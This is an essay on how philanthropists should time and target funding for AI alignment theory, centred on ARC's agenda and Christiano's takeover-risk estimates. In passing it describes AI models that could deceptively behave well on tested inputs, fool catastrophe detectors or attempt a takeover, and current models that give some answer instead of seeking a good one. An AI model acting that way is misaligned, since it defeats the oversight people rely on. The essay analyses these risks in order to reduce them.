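In 2026, donors began to argue openly about whether to save money to spend on AI labor later. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is a conversation between its researchers William MacAskill and Tom Davidson. The intelligence explosion is a possible period in which AI systems greatly speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a century of technological progress could then happen in a few years.

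MacAskill and Davidson discuss a case for spending most philanthropic money during this period instead of before it. A donor who invests now could plausibly multiply the money 10 to 100 times. Organizations struggle to grow because they have to hire people, and AI that can truly replace people would remove that obstacle. Donors could also direct AI researchers to neglected subjects, including interpretability and "armchair" fields such as population ethics. The argument applies well to alignment theory, which is also mostly an armchair field.

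Suppose a donor's money grows tenfold while the price of AI labor falls tenfold. The donor can then buy 100 times as much labor. This produces about four times as much research if $\eta$ is 0.3, and about 25 times as much if $\eta$ is 0.7. Removing the hiring obstacle would raise $\eta$, so that part of the argument matters at least as much as the investment returns.

MacAskill himself worries that scaling up philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of thinking can speed up. In the 12-step example, this would be like a review that nobody can shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems.

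Manifund, a charitable funding platform, replied in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund suggests 30% to 50% instead.

One reason it gives is that other donors are also investing in AI. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, other donors' money will have grown too, and the $10 billion will be only 1% of the trillion dollars given that year. If impact depends only on a donor's share of funding, waiting makes sense only if philanthropy matters at least 50 times as much in the later year. MacAskill could reply that it might, but few donors would want to rely on that.

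Manifund also points out that organizations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors get better at giving by practicing. For example, a theory group's first two definitions may fail, and its members need time to learn from that. Manifund isn't neutral, since it distributes donations itself and suggests, half seriously, that a donor could give its own program $100 million.

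MacAskill thinks the best use of money now will often be whatever lets a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund agrees, but thinks much ordinary giving already does this. Theory that makes later AI labor more productive fits MacAskill's description, though a proof AI agents will soon be able to produce does not. So even a donor who follows his advice could have a reason to fund some theory of the first kind now.

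Zvi Mowshowitz objects more strongly to saving. He expects saved money to have much less impact later because people will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of funding and few decisive opportunities left. He leaves out a middle case that matters for theory, in which alignment is still unsolved, people still have control, and useful AI labor is for sale. A donor who saves is betting on that case, and Christiano's argument suggests it may not last long.

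Some of the disagreement is about goals rather than labor. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* explains that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so he puts more weight on reaching the best of them than on survival itself. On that view, much of the important spending comes late. A donor who funds alignment theory to keep people from losing control of AI has less reason to wait. Forethought's researchers also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who include most of the people who might fund one or two theorists.

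Delaying theory work can also mean losing potential researchers. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for faster giving, argues that a dollar now can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, partly because talented young people are choosing their careers now. Its other main example, the timing of elections, has little to do with theory.

### Buying AI labor now

Funders can already buy AI labor, so they don't have to choose between human theorists today and AI labor later. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, written by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research in a personal capacity, proposes grants that grow in stages. A team might first get $5 million, including $3 million for computing. If it can show that more spending produces more safety, on a measure that it and the funder both accept, it gets $14 million and then $108 million, perhaps within months.

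A funder could use the first $5 million in grants to estimate $\eta$, which measures how quickly returns diminish for a particular kind of research. The spending models only assume a value for it. The funder would have more reason to save for cheaper labor if returns diminish slowly than if they diminish quickly.

The proposal expresses the most confidence about monitoring and testing AI systems, where agents can work on raising a score. It calls automated conceptual alignment research "the holy grail" but predicts that many grants for it will fail early. It reports from experience that current models are surprisingly weak at this work and seem to offer some answer instead of looking for a good one. More training would probably help quickly, but good training tasks are hard to find because they depend on how well the grader understands the concepts.

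The grants have the same difficulty, because a team can't qualify for the $14 million stage until it and the funder agree on a measure of progress, and no such measure exists yet for conceptual research. Someone would have to develop one before the money could buy much AI labor, so researchers can't put off that piece of theory until the labor is cheap.

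## Which theoretical work is worth funding now?

Some theoretical work can't wait, such as developing a measure of progress in conceptual research. Other kinds can, and AI systems already do some of them. To tell the two apart, a funder needs to know how easily later AI could replace the work, whether later AI would build on it, and how many of its steps must be done in sequence.

The theoretical work most worth funding now is hard for AI to replace, useful to later AI, and slow to produce. Theory that is useful but easy to replace will soon be cheap, so a funder who pays for it now is paying more to get it early.

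### Six kinds of theoretical work

| Kind of work | How easily could later AI replace it? | Would later AI build on it? | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and problem statements | Hard to say while people can't reliably grade them | Yes, heavily | Long |
| Counterexamples | Easily for precise claims, less easily for vague proposals | Yes, by avoiding dead ends | Usually short |
| New proof strategies | More easily every few months | Yes, if the strategy works on many problems | Medium |
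| Routine proofs | Very easily | A little | Short |
| Formal libraries | Easily, apart from the choice of definitions | Yes, constantly | Medium |
| Training of theorists | Not while people have to judge AI's work | Indirectly, through the people who direct and check it | Long |

These entries are rough judgments, and new AI models will probably change the answers about replacement first.

ARC's recent work shows why definitions and problem statements do well on this list. ARC proposed the *matching sampling principle*, which holds that for any type of network, some method can estimate a random network's behavior from its weights at least as well as sampling can. Mike Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that over about 15 months, this idea and others like it produced many concrete technical problems. Progress on those problems clarified the larger aim, which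 led to more technical progress. AI agents can speed up the technical part of each round, but the next round can't start until that part is done.

AI is already good at finding counterexamples to precise claims. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #178* that Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Proposals for aligning AI are rarely that precise, and researchers found the hidden-error problem in debate only through repeated experiments with people. A funder should therefore expect to pay people to find counterexamples to loosely stated proposals and leave precise claims to AI.

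ARC's estimators are an example of a new proof strategy. For simple networks, ARC starts with statistical properties of the inputs, such as their average and spread, and works out how each layer changes them. Winer says ARC still learns something important each time it builds an estimator for a new type of network. He also calls the work "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend it to transformers while another works on Turing machines. If ARC can hand a problem to an outside mathematician with little explanation, it can probably soon hand it to an AI agent. Paying people to do the work now is worthwhile mainly when the work is likely to change how ARC sees the larger problem.

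Routine proofs are the easiest work to stop funding, because later agents gain little from a lemma they could prove in minutes. A theorist may still want to write one to learn the subject or to test a definition.

A formal library is a collection of definitions and theorems, written in a language such as Lean, that later proofs can cite. Agents would use a library of alignment concepts constantly, but they can also write most of its proofs. Someone still has to decide what counts as a "debater" or a "judge", and a bad definition would affect every theorem that uses it. It makes more sense to pay a few experts to write and review the main definitions than to pay people for years to complete the library. Some public money already supports related work. The *Funded projects* page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lists experts in formal verification and in category theory,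 an abstract branch of mathematics, among the teams in its Safeguarded AI program.

Training theorists can take the longest. Someone who starts a five-year degree in 2026 will finish in 2031, which may be too late to direct much AI labor. A few months of work with an experienced theorist is a safer investment if timelines are short. Small grants for this have worked before. Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that grew into MATS, and it now counts the program among its most important grantees, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

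Resolution's founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams already limits how much money the field can use. But they don't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for that group. They are looking for ideas for postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

### Africa's advice to grantmakers

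Africa advises grantmakers to fund formalization and open-ended technical work, and to stop paying for the execution of well-specified tasks. He would support senior researchers with good judgment and tools that let them direct a lot of AI labor. He also thinks, with low confidence, that the field should hire many more such researchers.

Formalization includes most of the table's work on definitions and problem statements, while open-ended technical work includes new proof strategies. Africa expected AI to automate mathematics later than machine learning experiments, so he thought human theorists would remain essential for longer. He reported an argument that brute force can partly replace intuition in experiments, but that in theoretical computer science it's hard to verify that someone has simplified a problem in the right way.

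Africa's advice on formalization has held up better than his advice on open-ended technical work. Finding a new strategy for proving a precisely stated theorem is open-ended technical work in his sense, and GPT-6 Astra has since done it for several of Erdős's problems. Other work in the same category still looks hard to automate. Africa's example is Google DeepMind's research on debate, which went slowly despite a strong team and access to automation. The team ran into problems hard to anticipate, such as AI jurors whose judgments were too similar. A grantmaker following his reasoning today would probably favor projects like the debate research over projects that start from a finished theorem statement.

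Africa also says his case for human formalization would weaken if someone built a tool that quickly turned formal definitions into testable predictions. People could then check definitions much faster, and AI could learn to write better ones. Such a tool would be worth funding even though it would make theorists easier to replace. In the meantime, Africa suggests testing whether new models can formalize concerns and propose good research directions. These tests would cost little and help grantmakers notice when the advice is out of date.

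### What ARC is trying to do

ARC wants to find *mechanistic explanations* of neural networks, which explain how a network's internal structure produces its behavior. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a tester needs about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that even then, a smart enough model could fool the program meant to recognize a catastrophe. ARC would instead watch the network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use this record to estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to make that estimate as low as possible.

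Winer uses a problem about whole numbers to show what "mechanistic" means. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 at random and find that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%, assuming the other numbers resemble those checked. A mechanistic estimate starts with an argument that even and odd should be about equally common, and that knowing the answer for one number doesn't help predict the others. The 20 extra even cases then add only 20 to the expected total, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%.

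Checking many cases is more reliable for claims about whole numbers than for claims about a model, which might deceptively behave well on every input that people are likely to test. ARC therefore never assumes that a model's unseen behavior resembles what people have seen. Without this assumption, a mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if the argument behind it is wrong. ARC is betting that there is always a better argument to find in such cases.

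### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down, about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time, and a reduction in takeover risk from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. These are one director's judgments about his own program, in a post that also advertises jobs there, but they are useful because few other research programs publish estimates that others can dispute.

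A cut from 20% to 19.6% removes a fiftieth of the risk. If that whole reduction came from the 10% chance of achieving the ambitious goals, success would have to remove about a fifth of the total risk, compared with what would have happened without ARC. Some of the benefit comes from smaller successes, so the true figure is a little lower.

ARC can reach this goal only if two claims are true. The first is that every pattern in a network's behavior has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a behavior isn't much harder than training a network to produce it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

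If ARC is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of using a model's learned structure to improve an estimate, so Winer suggests watching for good toy examples. He would count them as a huge win and continued failure to find them as a huge red flag. A funder could stop early and save most of the money in many of the cases where ARC fails, which makes a one-year grant more attractive than the 10% figure suggests.

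Christiano has since described the danger as larger and closer. In lectures later in 2026 (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If ARC removed a fiftieth of that risk, the chance of a takeover would fall by about one percentage point. But he also warns that AI systems could attempt a takeover as early as the following year, which might leave ARC too little time to reduce the risk at all.

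### Would better use of existing methods save more?

Christiano's 20 to 30% is the chance that existing methods "break down", meaning that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. In the other 70 to 80% of futures, the methods could work in principle, but he thinks it's fairly likely that developers would still lose control by applying them badly. He also says that today's AI systems don't come close to testing the limits of existing methods.

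Christiano grants that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks technical people should, by default, work on reducing the risk of poor implementation. Better monitoring, testing and training inside AI companies may therefore be a better use of a funder's money than new theory, even if everything Christiano says about ARC is right.

Another participant in the discussion thinks he is too generous to existing methods. This participant argues that most of what the field calls alignment work is adding training tasks loosely associated with good behavior, and that no deployed technique has a real chance of scaling. If so, the chance of a breakdown is well above 30%, and the case for fundamentally new methods is stronger. The argument rests partly on recent security incidents, which seemed to occur at similar rates across companies that had invested very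 different amounts in alignment.

### Would ARC's mathematics make AI safer?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became skeptical of the program. He thinks the full plan has a close to zero chance of succeeding. ARC links to his critique from its website.

One concern about ARC's agenda is that it's unclear when someone has explained a model's behavior well enough. A related problem is that some of what a model learns is fact. No analysis of a network can show why Paris is the capital of France, so ARC needs a way to separate facts about the world from the computation that uses them. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that ARC can now study purely computational systems on their own. Failure there would be informative because ARC couldn't blame it on unexplainable facts, though success would still leave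 the problem of separating facts from computation in models trained on real data.

Winer is candid about how uneven the program is. Besides estimators and a way to use learned structure, ARC needs three further ingredients, though the last is optional:

- **Handling real-world inputs.** Over a few months, ARC turned this into a series of specific technical questions, but it has spent little time on them. They still require too much background to hand to outsiders.
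- **Deciding what behavior to reward.** Winer calls this the most neglected part of the program. Few people understand both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment well enough to work on it, and ARC won't be able to test its ideas for years.
- **Noticing when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons.** In the diamond example, this would mean noticing that the screen looks fine only because of the thief's picture. Nobody has turned this hope into a mathematical conjecture, and Winer writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work.

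The part of the program with the best results, estimating the behavior of random networks, is also the part that AI agents could most easily take over. The last two gaps consist mostly of missing definitions. A funder who believes in ARC could pay for work on these gaps rather than for extending the estimators to one more type of network. This may be hard to do quickly, since Winer thinks that useful work on what to reward depends on first understanding ARC's methods. Some of the program's work therefore has to be done in sequence, which favors starting early.

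A commenter on Christiano's post has a different worry, that if ARC finds a compact explanation of how a model does something difficult, developers might use it to build a cheaper model that does the same thing. ARC's success could then speed up the arrival of dangerous AI as well as make AI safer. Christiano doesn't say whether his estimate allows for this.

### A funder's estimate

A funder can quantify these disagreements by listing what has to happen for a grant to help. The values below are illustrative, and only the first is close to a published estimate, the middle of Christiano's range.

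| What has to happen | Value |
|---|---|
| Existing alignment methods fail | 0.25 |
| Later AI doesn't supply the missing theory in time | 0.4 |
| The grant makes the program succeed | 0.05 |
| Developers use the result | 0.5 |
| Share of the danger that the result removes | 0.8 |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.25 \times 0.4 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.002$$

or a cut of 0.2 percentage points in the risk of losing control of AI. The dispute over substitution is about the second value. Someone who expects AI to write the theory itself might use 0.1 instead of 0.4, which lowers the result to 0.05 points. For a program of routine proofs, even 0.01 might be generous, and the result would be 0.005 points.

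Each value should be the probability of an event given that the ones above it have happened. Suppose existing methods fail in 25 of 100 possible futures, and AI fails to supply the theory in 15, including 10 of those 25. The right value is then 10 out of 25, or 0.4, rather than the overall 0.15. There is reason to expect the two failures to cluster like this, because people will have less reason to trust AI researchers if existing methods have failed, and Christiano expects human attention to be scarce at that point.

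AI labor also affects the third value, because a program with better AI tools is more likely to succeed. Suppose better tools double that value from 0.05 to 0.1 and reduce the second only from 0.4 to 0.3. The result rises from 0.2 to 0.3 points, which makes the grant more valuable. If the tools instead reduce the second value to 0.1, the result falls to 0.1 points. A funder therefore needs to estimate whether AI will help this program more than it helps everyone else do without it.

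The last value can also be misleading. Removing 80% of the danger cuts the risk by the full 0.2 points only if a takeover would otherwise be certain once existing methods fail. Christiano thinks people could still avoid one in other ways, such as agreeing not to build AI they can't control. If the chance of a takeover after existing methods fail is 50%, the grant cuts the risk by only 0.1 points.

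A similar calculation applies to grants for implementing existing methods better. Suppose these methods could work in 75% of futures, but developers implement them poorly and lose control in a fifth of those, which is a 15% risk. A grant would match the 0.2 points by preventing one in 75 of these failures, or the 0.05 points by preventing one in 300. A funder who thinks the same money could do this should prefer the practical work. But many more people already do this work, so an additional grant may achieve less than the size of the risk suggests.

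### Who pays for theory now?

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is by far the largest recent commitment to alignment theory, although it also pays for experiments. For comparison, the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave ARC a two-year, $1.25 million grant in November 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*.

Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (July 2026) that the grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with the funder. It gives two main reasons for the grant's size. First, AI developers are moving fast with far more resources than academics and small nonprofits, and Resolution wants to give rigorous research a fairer chance of keeping up. Second, it argues that AI can help theory more than it can help research aimed only at raising a score, because theorists have more ways to tell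 whether a result is right. As the recipient, Resolution had an incentive to find these reasons persuasive.

Resolution would also consider it useful to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard, so the grant pays for counterexamples as well as solutions. Its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, so they want to pursue many. If ten programs each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. The real chance would be lower, because programs in one organization share researchers, tools and probably some mistaken assumptions.

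The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has instead spread its money widely. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and a total of £27 million from government, companies and philanthropists, an average of £450,000 per project. About one in 13 of the more than 800 applications succeeded.

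Much of this money supports framing, though not all of it goes to theory. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. They ask, among other things, what designers should let an AI system remember, a question with no close equivalent in research on people. Another project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, develops a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, then tests whether the resulting models are more predictable. AISI says it chose projects from many fields because it believes alignment needs ideas from all of them.

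OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project. The company relies on today's dominant methods, but according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it wants to support research that would still matter if those methods don't scale. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* adds that outsiders doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" would be especially important in that case. This is close to Christiano's argument for ARC.

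UK AISI had planned to open another round of grant applications in the summer of 2026, but the website for its program, *The Alignment Project*, now says applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. Several members of its alignment team have left for Resolution, which has only a small budget for grants to others.

Theorists who don't work at a large organization may therefore find it harder to get funding just as AI makes good problem statements more useful. Younger theorists may find it especially hard, since Resolution isn't looking for people who need much mentoring. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, 50 two-year positions for these theorists would cost $10 million, a sixteenth of what Coefficient Giving has committed to Resolution. Finding enough experienced theorists to supervise them would probably be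 harder than finding the money.
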